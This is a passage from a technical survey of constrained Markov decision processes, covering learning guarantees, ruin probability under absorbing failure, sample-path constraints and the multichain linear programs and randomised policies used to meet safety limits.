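F will usually be the robot's least visited state, so the exploration rule may make the robot fail on purpose in order to visit F. With q = 0.1, the robot spends about ten steps in F per visit, but with q = 0 it never leaves. The theory excludes that case by requiring the prior to include only communicating models whose diameters are below some common limit.

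The bounds on regret and violation are both of order D S√(AT). They are Bayesian, meaning they average over both environments drawn from the prior and the randomness of the run. The learner doesn't need to know T or D. Provodin and colleagues point out that D can be much smaller than the mixing time, which in some environments is of order D^S.

As printed, Provodin and colleagues' definition of regret counts only the steps whose cost is above the benchmark, and steps below it don't offset them. With q = 0.1, the robot that always goes fast meets the constraint, but its violation under this definition would grow in proportion to T. The bound therefore presumably refers to the signed totals. The paper also uses D to bound the bias span of the best constrained policy, citing a result for MDPs without constraints. This step is close to the one Chen and colleagues dispute and seems to need a separate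 proof.

### Weakly communicating environments

For weakly communicating MDPs, Chen and colleagues treat the run as a series of finite problems. They divide it into K episodes of H steps, each of which starts wherever the previous one ended. Their proof rests on a simple inequality. If a stationary policy has average reward J from every state, its expected total reward over H steps satisfies

|expected total reward − HJ| ≤ bias span,

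whatever the starting state. The best permitted policy could therefore take over at the start of any episode and lose at most one bias span. The same holds for cost, so the algorithm allows each episode a cost of Hτ plus the span of that policy's cost bias.

This step fails if an episode ends in an absorbing failure state. The loss is then the full HJ, and it recurs in every later episode.

Shortening the episodes reduces the effect of estimation errors but adds boundaries between episodes. The boundaries contribute at most T/H spans to the regret, where H is the episode length. Estimation errors contribute about S√(AHT), because the values of two states can differ by as much as H within an episode. Setting H to about T^(1/3) balances the two contributions and makes the regret and violation of order T^(2/3). For example, a run of a million steps has 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and both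 contributions are of order 10,000 if S, A and the span are ignored. The learner is efficient, since it solves one linear program per episode.

Chen and colleagues improve the rate to √T by considering only plans whose values differ by at most twice the true bias span. The span then replaces H in the estimation error, so episodes can be longer. But the extra condition makes the planning problem non-convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

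In a May 2026 paper on weakly communicating CMDPs, Yu and colleagues study environments too large for a table, using linear CMDPs, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of known features. Their algorithm reduces any estimated value that is too far above the lowest one and changes the penalty on cost after each episode. Its regret and violation are of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best previous efficient method. The proof uses strong duality, which means that some fixed penalty weight reproduces the value of the constrained problem.

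The changing penalty causes difficulty because it alters the reward that the learner is trying to maximise, and so every estimated value. The September paper on state augmentation by Yu and colleagues keeps the reward function fixed by adding the running violation z to the state. The learner receives

r_t + Φ(z_t) − Φ(z_{t+1})

at step t, where Φ is a function known as a Huber potential:

- Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0
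- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W

Here W = √T and Λ = 2/γ, where γ is the amount by which some policy can keep its average cost below the threshold. In the sum of the shaped rewards, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Σ r_t − Φ(z_{T+1}). The total penalty therefore depends only on the violation at the end of the run.

The slope of Φ never exceeds Λ, so the reward for a single step stays bounded however large the violation becomes, unlike with a purely quadratic penalty. The slope is also steep enough to deter a large violation, because each unit of violation can raise total reward by at most about 1/γ, apart from terms of order √T. The learner knows the costs and the threshold, so it doesn't have to estimate how z changes.

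The resulting algorithm has regret and violation of order √T with high probability. Yu and colleagues believe it is the first efficient algorithm with this guarantee for weakly communicating CMDPs with finitely many states. Efficient here means that it takes a polynomial number of operations, of order S²A T^(5/2). For the robot and a million steps, that is about 8 × 10^15 operations.

Yu and colleagues also ran 32,000-step simulations on a small chain of states. With their algorithm, both totals grew more slowly than T. The efficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues earned more than the benchmark, but its violation grew linearly. Linear growth over 32,000 steps doesn't contradict a T^(2/3) bound, because the bound's constant may be large.

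The new method still relies on being able to return. Like Chen and colleagues' method, it compares the learner with a policy that can take over in any state at a bounded loss. It also requires that policy's bias spans as inputs, and these don't exist when two starting states have different long-run averages.

### What the Slater condition contributes

The Slater condition guarantees that some policy's average cost is below the threshold by a gap γ. For the robot with a hazard-free slow action and τ = 0.01, always going slow has zero average cost, so γ = 0.01. The gap ensures that the planning problem still has a solution when the learner's estimated model is slightly wrong, and it limits how large the penalty on cost has to be. In the papers by Chen and by Yu, the learner knows the size of the gap but not which policy achieves it. The learner in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement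 Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) satisfies the constraints throughout learning, but it knows the transition probabilities in advance.

The condition alone doesn't ensure that the learner can return. Yu and colleagues state it only for the initial state, so it holds for the robot with q = 0, which starts in W and can go slow forever. Chen and colleagues use a stricter version for ergodic MDPs, which requires a gap from every starting state and so excludes this robot. In a weakly communicating MDP the two versions are equivalent, because a learner in any state can travel to where the safe policy works.

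The table compares the guarantees. "Efficient" means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Provodin and colleagues use a stricter standard and rate both the algorithm of Singh and colleagues and the T^(2/3) algorithm of Chen and colleagues as inefficient.

| Work | Environment | Regret | Violation | Efficient | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Every policy reaches every state | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes | T |
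| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | Ergodic | √T | Constant | Yes | T, t_mix, t_hit, Slater gap |
| Satheesh and Aggarwal | Unichain | √T plus approximation error | √T plus approximation error | Yes | T, upper limits on hitting times, Slater gap |
| Provodin and colleagues | Communicating | D S√(AT), Bayesian | D S√(AT), Bayesian | Yes | A prior over models of bounded diameter |
| Chen and colleagues, linear program | Weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes | T, bias spans |
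| Chen and colleagues, span constraints | Weakly communicating | √T | √T | No | T, bias spans |
| Yu and colleagues, May 2026 | Weakly communicating, linear | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes | Features, Slater gap |
| Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | Weakly communicating | √T | √T | Yes | T, bias spans, Slater gap |

The √T rate can't be improved for regret and violation together, apart from logarithmic factors.

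### When repair is possible but slow

The bounds become uninformative well before q reaches zero. Suppose a repair takes a million steps on average, so that D is a million, and ignore constants and logarithms. With two states and two actions, D S√(AT) is below T only when

T > D²S²A = 10^12 × 4 × 2 = 8 × 10^12.

At one step per second, this takes about 250,000 years. In any shorter run, the bound allows the robot to exceed the threshold by 1 on every step, which is more than is possible. Lowering the bound on the average excess to 0.01 would require a run 10,000 times longer.

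Using the bias span instead of the diameter D helps only if repairs are quick. With q = 0.1, the best permitted policy has a cost-bias span of about 10, while D is 1,000. With million-step repairs, the best permitted policy spends 1% of its time in F and has a cost-bias span of 990,000, almost the same as D.

Loose proofs are part of the problem. A single failure with a million-step repair adds about 990,000 to the cumulative violation. If the robot then goes slow, it takes 0.01 off per step, so it needs 99 million steps to offset the excess. This is far less than 8 × 10^12, but it may still be longer than the robot's working life. Provodin and colleagues also list a lower bound of order √(DSAT), which no algorithm can beat in every environment. In this example, it falls below T after four million steps, so better algorithms or proofs might close much of the gap.

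### Unreachable states

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) designed the algorithm TUCRL for unconstrained MDPs that they call "non-communicating". It addresses the problem that a model may include states that can't occur. For example, a model of a car on a hill might list every combination of position and speed, including some the car can never reach.

An optimistic learner may keep looking for unreachable states because it has never visited them and so can't rule out that they are reachable and highly rewarding. TUCRL excludes a move to an unvisited state once it has tried the relevant action often enough without seeing that move. Its regret grows like √T, with a factor that depends on the diameter of the reachable part of the state space.

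TUCRL's guarantee assumes that the learner starts in a set of mutually reachable states and can't leave it, so the learner must be able to return from every state it can reach. TUCRL could handle a model of the robot that included an impossible state, such as a battery charged to 150%. The guarantee doesn't cover the robot with q = 0, which can reach F but can't return.

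## What does the constraint mean when a failure is permanent?

If a robot can leave the failed state F and return to work, an average cost of 0.01 means that it spends 1% of its time in F. If F is absorbing and every step in it costs 1, the same average means that the robot has a 1% chance of ever failing. The constraint then limits the share of runs that end in failure, but only if the model keeps assigning a cost at every step after the robot fails.

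### Average cost as ruin probability

The ruin probability is the probability that a run ever enters an absorbing failure state. Omidi and colleagues prove that it equals the expected average cost when every step in the failure state costs 1 and no other step costs anything. Their argument has three steps:

- The expected cost at step t is the probability that the robot is in F at that step.
- The robot can't leave F, so this is also the probability that it has failed by step t.
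- That probability can only rise with t, and its limit is the ruin probability. When a sequence approaches a limit, its running average approaches the same limit.

In symbols,

lim (1/T) Σ P(robot is in F at step t) = P(robot ever enters F),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and T grows without limit. This holds for every policy, including those that count steps or remember the past. A failure at step 10 and a failure at step 10 million contribute equally.

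Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, had already proved a version of the identity under a weaker condition. Under the policy in use, the process must never leave the failure set once it enters, but it may leave under other policies. The identity therefore also covers a robot that can be repaired but whose policy never calls for repair.

A threshold of 0.01 thus lets one run in a hundred end in permanent failure. Omidi and colleagues show how the size of this allowance affects outcomes in a simulation of a ship that steers down a windy river towards a port. The ship is wrecked if it hits an island or a riverbank, and it can also anchor for good in shallow water. If the probability of a wreck may be at most 5%, the best policy reaches the port in 8% of runs and anchors in 87%. At a limit of 15%, it reaches the port in 40%. At a limit of 35%, the constraint no longer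 affects the best policy, and the ship never anchors for good, reaches the port in 67% of runs and is wrecked in 33%.

For the robot with q = 0, consider a policy that goes fast for n steps and slow ever after. Its ruin probability is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is 0.00996 for n = 10 and 0.01095 for n = 11. The threshold of 0.01 therefore allows ten fast steps in an unlimited life. The robot may take them in the first minute or one per century. With q = 0.1, the same threshold allowed it to go fast all the time.

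Even these ten fast steps aren't worth taking if the goal is to maximize average reward. They add about 5 units to the total, which don't affect the long-run average, while the 1% risk lowers the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.495. They raise the expected total only if the run is shorter than about 1,000 steps. The constraint matters when a risk can bring a lasting gain, as it does for the ship.

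### The average over time and the average over runs

Each run of the ten-fast-steps policy has a long-run average cost of either 0 or 1, and 0.00996 is the average over runs. The 2026 paper *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* defines ergodicity as agreement between these two averages. It warns that when they differ, an expected value may be uninformative for someone who cares about how one agent fares over time.

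Because of this gap, the surviving runs offset the violation of a failed one. Suppose the ruin probability is exactly 0.01. Out of 100 runs, one fails on average and exceeds the threshold by 0.99 on every later step. The other 99 each stay 0.01 below it, for a total of 0.99 per step. The expected cumulative violation therefore stops growing, even though the failed robot never recovers. If failures were repairable, a run could offset its own excess on later steps.

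*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. One trip is worth about 89 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. Even with no limit on trips, its expected total is about 8,900 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

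This example is a reason not to judge trips one at a time. The average-reward criterion already ranks the two routes correctly, since always going direct has a long-run average of zero. The two averages agree for that policy because every run eventually ends in destruction. This follows from the paper's theorem that the averages agree in the long run if the process has a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle. The paper's remark that absorbing failures break ergodicity therefore needs a qualification. The averages differ when only some runs fail.

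Taking the long-run average does not close this gap, because the criterion is still an expectation over runs. The paper illustrates the problem with a coin-toss game in which an agent repeatedly bets all its wealth, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so almost every run ends up near zero while a shrinking share of very lucky runs raises the expectation. Permanent failure reverses the imbalance, with many intact runs offsetting a few ruined ones. The remedies the paper reviews aim at the long-term growth of a single run's reward and include no limit on cost.

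Which average matters depends on who bears the loss. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2011) describes a file server that gives 20% of users a connection of 2,000 kB per second and the rest 20 kB per second. The operator can reasonably measure performance by the mean of 416 kB per second, but a single user wants to know the chance of getting a fast connection. Similarly, the owner of 1,000 cheap robots can treat a ruin probability of 1% as an expected loss of ten robots, but someone with a single irreplaceable robot has a 1% chance of losing it permanently.

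Even for the fleet owner, the expected average cost doesn't show how failures cluster. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, failures may be independent, with ten robots typically failing, or a shared fault may destroy the whole fleet with probability 1%. The expected average cost per robot is 0.01 in both cases.

### How the model charges for failure

The identity depends on the failed state incurring a cost forever. Suppose instead that the crash costs 1 once and the failed state costs nothing afterwards. A finite total cost adds nothing to the long-run average, however large it is, so every policy meets the constraint, including always going fast.

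The table shows how the meaning of a threshold of 0.01 depends on the model, assuming that working steps cost nothing.

| Charge for failure | Expected average cost | Ruin probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step for ever | Ruin probability | Up to 1% |
| 0.5 per step for ever | Half the ruin probability | Up to 2% |
| 0.01 per step for ever | At most 0.01 | Any |
| One charge of any finite size | 0 | Any |
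| 1 per step for ever, with a hazard in every action | 1 | No policy meets the limit |

In the last row, the robot's slow action also has a hazard. Even if that hazard is one in a billion per step, so that a robot taking one slow step per second lasts about 32 years on average, its average cost is still 1. If a modeller rounds the hazard down to zero, the constraint becomes easy to meet, so whether it can be met depends on a difference that no realistic amount of testing could detect.

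Ordinary costs complicate this further. If surviving runs have an average cost of m and a failed robot costs 1 per step, a policy with ruin probability p has an expected average cost of

p + (1 − p)m.

With m = 0.005 and a threshold of 0.01, the ruin probability may be at most 0.5%. If the robot cuts its ordinary cost to zero, the limit on ruin rises to 1%. A single constraint therefore allows a higher risk of permanent failure when the robot reduces a minor cost, such as lateness.

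If the failed state costs less than the working state, failure helps meet the constraint. A broken wireless sensor uses no power. Suppose the cap on average power is 0.5 and a policy uses 0.6 while the sensor works. If the policy also breaks the sensor in one run out of six, the expected average falls to 0.5. The policy loses the reward from those runs, but the power constraint does not discourage the breakage.

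### A constraint on every run

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require a run's average cost to stay within the threshold with probability one. This sample-path constraint is stricter than an expected-cost constraint, which applies the threshold only after averaging over runs.

The two versions agree for the robot with q = 0.1 that always goes fast. With probability one, a run spends a long-run share of 0.0099 of its time in F, so both versions allow this policy. They disagree when runs of the same policy have different averages.

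This can happen without permanent failure. The earlier machine can switch between a busy mode costing 1 per step and an idle mode costing nothing, with a threshold of 0.5. If it tosses a coin at the start and stays in one mode forever, its expected average cost is 0.5, but half of its runs cost 1 per step, so it violates the sample-path constraint. If it instead switches modes with a small probability ε at each step, every run averages 0.5 and the machine meets both versions of the constraint. Ross and Varadarajan prove that a communicating MDP has nearly optimal stationary policies that meet the sample-path constraint whenever some policy meets it. Their 1991 paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extends the result to environments with regions that can't be left.

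With an absorbing failure state that costs 1 per step, any run that fails has an average cost of 1. The sample-path constraint with any threshold below 1 therefore requires the probability of failure to be zero, so the robot with q = 0 is never allowed to go fast.

The threshold then has no effect on the accepted risk, since survival must be certain whether the threshold is 0.01 or 0.99. A tiny unavoidable risk can also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If unpacking the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it, no policy satisfies the constraint, although this risk would barely affect the expected version.

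A sample-path constraint makes plans more consistent than an expected constraint does. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the only optimal policy in a multichain MDP can violate this principle under an expected constraint, which cannot happen under a sample-path constraint.

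For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to a town or a city. The town has no dangers. The city has a crossing that destroys the robot with probability 2% but otherwise leads to better work for life. Before the robot knows its destination, a plan to cross if it reaches the city has a ruin probability of 1%, so a threshold of 1% allows it. Once the robot is in the city, the same plan has a ruin probability of 2%, and a planner who applies the threshold again must reject it.

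*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) resolves Haviv's example by changing the constraint at the states the process reaches. In the city, the limit would become 2%. This restores consistency, but the people in the city then face twice the nominal risk because the robot might have gone elsewhere. The sample-path version forbids the crossing both before and after the robot arrives.

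A third kind of constraint limits ordinary costs and the risk of failure separately. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise an expected average while requiring that the run's own average meet a threshold with a chosen probability. Their example is an investor who wants the highest expected return, subject to a 95% chance of not losing money in the long run. For the robot, a designer could require an average cost of at most 0.01 in at least 99.9% of runs. The 0.01 then limits ordinary costs within a run and the 99.9% limits the risk of failure, so lower ordinary costs can no longer offset a higher risk of failure.

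However, this constraint does not limit how bad the remaining 0.1% of runs may be. Such a run may involve a permanent wreck or have an average cost of 0.011. The distinction between these outcomes has to come from the reward and any further constraints.

Singh and colleagues claim to be the first to study learning under hard sample-path constraints, and they say that Ross and Varadarajan's work covers only known MDPs. But the assumptions Singh and colleagues make exclude the robot even when repairs are quick.

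### Limiting ruin or total cost directly

A designer can also limit the probability of ruin directly. Ávila and Junca maximise the probability of reaching a target set, subject to a limit on the probability of ever entering a bad set. The process may continue after it enters the bad set, so the failure need not be absorbing. They add a marker to the state that records whether the process has ever entered the bad set. The marker never switches back, so its long-run average is the probability of at least one visit.

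The same marker corrects the problem with the one-off charge. If the model assigns a cost of 1 to every step from the crash onwards, even when the robot is back at work, the average cost again equals the probability of ever crashing. The drawback is that later crashes add nothing, so a robot that has crashed once can crash every day afterwards without raising its average cost.

A limit on ruin probability applies to one deployment. If 100 owners each run a robot with a ruin probability of 1%, and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one robot fails. The limit also doesn't distinguish between policies that are certain to fail eventually. One remedy is to limit the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. With a slow-action hazard of 0.0001, always going slow keeps this probability below 1% for 100 steps. But someone has to choose the number of steps,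 and the risk of failure after them is unrestricted.

Another option is to limit the expected total cost instead of the average. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, study problems in which the objective and constraints are all expected total costs over an infinite run. If a permanent crash incurs a one-time cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost equals the probability of ruin. Limiting the total therefore limits that probability, whereas the same one-time cost would vanish in a long-run average.

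A total can also weight failures by severity. Suppose burning out the motor adds 1 to the total, falling onto a person adds 100, and either ends the run. A limit of 0.01 on the expected total then allows a 1% chance of the first, a 0.01% chance of the second, or a mixture of the two. The weights make the tradeoff between failures explicit, but the designer has to choose them.

A limit on total cost doesn't work for costs that recur. The robot that always goes fast with q = 0.1 spends only 1% of its time in repair, but over an infinite run its total cost is infinite. Any finite limit on the total would forbid this policy and every other policy that keeps incurring cost. A system with both recurring and permanent costs needs an average limit for delays and energy and a separate total limit for permanent harm.

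### Hazards that add up to a fixed limit

A limit on ruin over an unlimited life can be turned into a limit for each step. Let h_t be the hazard at step t, given that the robot is still working. The ruin probability is at most the sum of all the hazards, so it stays within a limit δ if that sum does. One suitable schedule is

h_t ≤ 6δ/(π²t²),

because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. For δ = 0.01, the limits on the first three steps are about 0.0061, 0.0015 and 0.0007.

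This schedule lets the robot with q = 0, whose fast action has a hazard of 0.001, go fast on the first two steps. It may go fast with a probability of about 68% on the third step and six in a million on the thousandth. In total, it takes about 4.4 fast steps on average, compared with ten under the plain limit on ruin. The robot cannot use all of the allowance for the first two steps because none of its actions is risky enough.

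The designer may distribute the risk differently, such as by saving most of it for a time when fast action is more valuable, but the hazards must fall quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the robot goes fast with probability 1/t at step t. Its hazard is then 0.001/t, which tends to zero, but the sum grows without bound, so failure is eventually certain. The chance of surviving a million steps is about 98.6%, and it stays above one half for more than 10^300 steps. Because the robot eventually fails, the policy's expected average cost is still 1.

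No schedule with a finite sum can allow a constant risk at every step. If the slow action has a hazard of 0.0001, it exceeds the limit above from the eighth step onwards, and the robot has no safer action. The robot also can't follow a schedule without knowing the hazards, or at least upper limits on them, which are hard to estimate when each failure ends the run.

### Average cost among survivors

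When every policy eventually fails, a designer may want to measure the cost before failure. One criterion is the average cost over the first T steps in runs still intact at step T, as T grows. This can describe the ordinary performance of a machine with a limited life, but on its own it does not limit failure. A robot that always goes fast incurs no cost for as long as it works, so it meets any threshold.

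The mathematics comes from the theory of quasi-stationary distributions, which describe where a process tends to be, given that it has not yet been absorbed. *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions* (2016) applies them to a controlled population that is certain to die out. Under each fixed policy, the process has an absorption rate λ, and if it starts from the quasi-stationary distribution, its probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt).

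This rate distinguishes between policies that have the same average cost. If the hazard per step is 0.0001 when going slow and 0.001 when going fast, a limit of 0.0005 on the long-run hazard per step allows going slow but not going fast. The robot will still fail eventually under this limit, and the limit doesn't account for how much damage the failure does.

Conditioning on survival can also reward danger. Suppose a working machine is either cool or hot, and the cost is the share of time it spends hot. A cool machine becomes hot with probability 0.1 per step. A hot machine cools with probability 0.1, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays hot. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) explains how to analyse such a case: keep only the transition probabilities among working states and find the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Here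 the matrix is

| From | To cool | To hot |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hot | 0.1 | 0.8 |

and its largest eigenvalue is 0.962. In the long run, a machine that is still working therefore has a hazard of about 3.8% per step. Among machines that have survived a long time, 38% are hot at the moment of inspection. Over their whole past lives, they spent about 28% of their time hot. The share at inspection is higher because some of the machines that are hot now are about to fail.

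If a hot machine instead fails with probability 0.9 and otherwise cools, the long-run hazard rises to 8.9% per step. But the survivors have spent only 1.2% of their time hot, because machines that got hot rarely survived. This more dangerous machine therefore satisfies a 10% limit on survivors' time spent hot, while the safer one violates it. The criterion needs a separate limit on the ruin probability or the absorption rate.

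## Can the best policy be computed when the model is known?

If a planner knows every transition probability, reward and cost before the run begins, it can find the best attainable average reward without exploring, by solving a linear program. Such a program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. In a unichain MDP, the solution translates directly into a stationary policy. If some states can't be left, the program still gives the right value, but the policy that attains it may have to choose at random whether to risk permanent failure.

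### Planning with shares of time

The variables of the program are the long-run shares of time x(s,a) that make up the occupation measure. Write p(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The planner maximises Σ r(s,a) x(s,a), the average reward, subject to four conditions:

- Σ_a x(s′,a) = Σ x(s,a) p(s′|s,a) for every state s′
- Σ x(s,a) = 1
- Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ τ
- x(s,a) ≥ 0

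The first condition requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it in the long run. The second requires the shares of time to sum to one, and the third limits the average cost.

To read a policy off the solution, the planner divides each action's share by the total share of its state:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_a′ x(s,a′).

If a state has a total share of zero, any action will do there, because in a unichain MDP the process ends up in the same recurrent class whichever action it takes.

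For the robot whose repairs take 20 steps on average (q = 0.05), the balance equation for the failed state F is 0.001 × x(W,fast) = 0.05 × x(F). Setting x(F) to its limit of 0.01 gives x(W,fast) = 0.5 and leaves 0.49 for x(W,slow). The robot should therefore go fast on 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5%, of its working steps, and it earns 0.745 per step.

This policy randomises in only one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that in a unichain MDP with K cost limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most K states, and that a linear program finds it.

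### Adding the way there

The program above doesn't include the starting state. This makes no difference in a unichain MDP, but it matters in the earlier three-state example from Omidi and colleagues. There, the agent can wait at the start or make a try, which may move it permanently to the goal or the forbidden state. Their parameter β is the share of decisive tries that end in the forbidden state. With β set to 0.1, a try leaves the agent at the start with probability 0.9, moves it to the goal with probability 0.09, and moves it to the forbidden state with probability 0.01. The reward is 1 per step at the goal and the cost is 1 per step in the forbidden state, so the average reward is the probability of reaching the goal and the average cost is the probability of reaching the forbidden state.

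The unichain program has a solution here with x(goal) = 1 and every other variable at zero. This solution satisfies all four conditions because a process already at the goal stays there. But no policy reaches the goal from the start with probability above 0.9.

*Constrained Markov Decision Chains* was an early attempt to remove the restriction to a single recurrent class. It uses Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits a large linear program into smaller ones and coordinates their solutions. The approach now in common use instead adds a second set of variables, y(s,a), which track how the process gets from its starting state to where it settles. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach to Kallenberg.

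Let b(s′) be the probability that the run starts in s′. The program keeps the balance condition on x, the limit on cost and the requirement that no variable be negative. It replaces the condition that the shares sum to one with

Σ_a x(s′,a) + Σ_a y(s′,a) = b(s′) + Σ y(s,a) p(s′|s,a) for every state s′.

The right-hand side is the probability that the run starts in s′ plus the flow that arrives from elsewhere. The left-hand side splits this total into a part that settles in s′ for the long run and a part that moves on. For a state s that the process eventually leaves for good, y(s,a) is the expected number of times the process takes action a there, which can exceed one. Summing the condition over all states cancels the y terms and leaves Σ x(s,a) = 1, so the program no longer needs this as a separate constraint.

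The balance condition on x is still necessary. Without it, a planner could set x(start,try) = 1 and every y to zero, as if the agent could try forever without leaving the start.

The y variables also give a simple formula for the probability of ruin. For the robot that can't be repaired, the condition at F reduces to x(F) = 0.001 × y(W,fast). This probability is the hazard of a fast step multiplied by the expected number of fast steps, so a limit of 0.01 allows ten fast steps on average.

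### A lottery between trying and waiting

Now let the permitted ruin probability in the three-state example be 0.09. A stationary policy tries with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, the agent eventually leaves the start and ends in the forbidden state with probability 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which exceeds the limit. Trying less often delays the outcome but doesn't change this probability. The only stationary policy within the limit therefore never tries, so the agent never reaches the goal.

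The agent does much better with a lottery. At the start, it draws "try" with probability 0.9 or "wait" with probability 0.1, and it keeps to the result for the rest of the run. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is exactly the limit.

The program confirms these numbers. An agent that keeps trying needs ten tries on average to leave the start, and it keeps trying in nine runs out of ten, so y(start,try) = 9. The long-run shares are 0.81 for the goal, 0.09 for the forbidden state and 0.10 for waiting at the start. The conditions become:

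- Start: 0.10 + 9 = 1 + 0.9 × 9
- Goal: 0.81 = 0.09 × 9
- Forbidden state: 0.09 = 0.01 × 9

The last two lines also show that no policy can do better. Whatever the agent does, its probability of reaching the goal is nine times its probability of failing, so a limit of 0.09 on failure caps success at 0.81.

Omidi and colleagues use this family of examples to prove that the gap between the best policy and the best stationary one can be arbitrarily close to 1. With β = 0.01 and a limit of 0.0099, no stationary policy within the limit ever reaches the goal, but a lottery reaches it with probability 0.98. The gap is this large because the limit is slightly below the risk of always trying, which is 0.01. If the limit were 0.01, the stationary policy that always tries would be allowed and would succeed with probability 0.99.

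An agent that can count its tries doesn't need an initial draw. If β = 0.1 again and the agent tries up to 21 times, then waits forever, its ruin probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^21), or about 0.089. Always allowing a 22nd try would exceed the limit, but the agent could make that try with a probability of about 86% and match the lottery exactly.

| Policy | Reaches goal | Fails | Waits forever |
|---|---|---|---|
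| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always try | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Try 21 times, then wait | 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.109 |

### From the solution to a policy

The usual way to read a policy off the multichain program is to use the x variables in states where the process settles and the y variables elsewhere. This rule fails in the example because the start has a positive long-run share, all from waiting, so the rule gives the policy that always waits. Using the y variables first gives the policy that always tries, which breaks the limit. Omidi and colleagues show that the usual rule is safe when the program's best solution stays strictly below the permitted risk, since the limit then does not affect the answer.

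Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, combine the two policies. The agent begins with the one based on y and at some random moment changes permanently to the one based on x. As Omidi and colleagues set out the rule, an agent in state s that hasn't yet changed does so with probability

x(s) / (x(s) + y(s)),

where x(s) and y(s) are totals over the actions in s.

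At the start in the three-state example, this probability is 0.10/9.10, or 1/91. Before each step, the agent gives up for good with probability 1/91 and otherwise tries once more. A try settles the matter one time in ten, so the chance that the agent gives up before it reaches either final state is

(1/91) / (1/91 + 0.1 × 90/91) = 0.1.

The outcome is the same as with a single draw at the start. The agent only has to remember whether it has given up.

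The same construction works in less obvious cases. In a six-state example, Omidi and colleagues permit a ruin probability of 0.15. The policy based on x reaches the goal with probability 0.38 and has a ruin probability of 0.04. The policy based on y reaches the goal with probability 0.59 but has a ruin probability of 0.19. Switching from the y policy to the x policy at the prescribed random time reaches the goal with probability 0.54 and has a ruin probability of exactly 0.15.

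Atia and colleagues object that the switch may not occur within a finite number of steps. Omidi and colleagues cite a lemma by Krass and Vrieze showing that it does with probability one. Both can be right if the objection is that no fixed number of steps is always enough. In the three-state example, the chance that the agent has not yet switched falls by about 11% per step, so it becomes negligible after a few hundred steps but never reaches zero.

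Another objection is that the agent's memory of having switched lies outside the MDP. Krass and Vrieze show that a planner can always add states and actions to the model so that a stationary policy suffices. In the example, one extra state, "given up", would be enough. The agent would enter it from the start with probability 1/91 per step and could not leave. Atia and colleagues reply that this still doesn't give a stationary policy for the original problem.

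Their own approach is to search only among stationary policies whose behaviour is guaranteed to match the program's solution. The broadest of their three main classes contains policies that end up in the MDP's terminal components and have one recurrent class in each. A terminal component is a set of mutually reachable states that no action can leave. In one of their examples, an agent moves from a large frozen island to one of two smaller islands, can't return, and must divide its time there between collecting logs, building a canoe and fishing.

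This restriction doesn't suit problems where failure is avoidable. The robot that can't be repaired has only one terminal component, the failed state F, because the fast action can lead out of the working state. Every policy in the class therefore breaks the robot, and the class excludes the policy that always goes slow. Atia and colleagues give a condition under which an optimal stationary policy exists outside their classes, but they note that finding the best stationary policy in general would require a combinatorial search.

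### Is a lottery an acceptable way to meet a safety limit?

The lottery meets the limit as written, since the ruin probability before the draw is 0.09. Once an agent has drawn "try", its ruin probability is 0.10, which the limit was supposed to rule out. The lottery lowers the average ruin probability only by adding runs in which the agent does nothing.

A lottery can make any dangerous option permissible if the chance of drawing it is small enough. For example, if an action wrecks the robot half the time, a limit of 0.01 on the probability of a wreck allows the robot to take that action in one run out of fifty.

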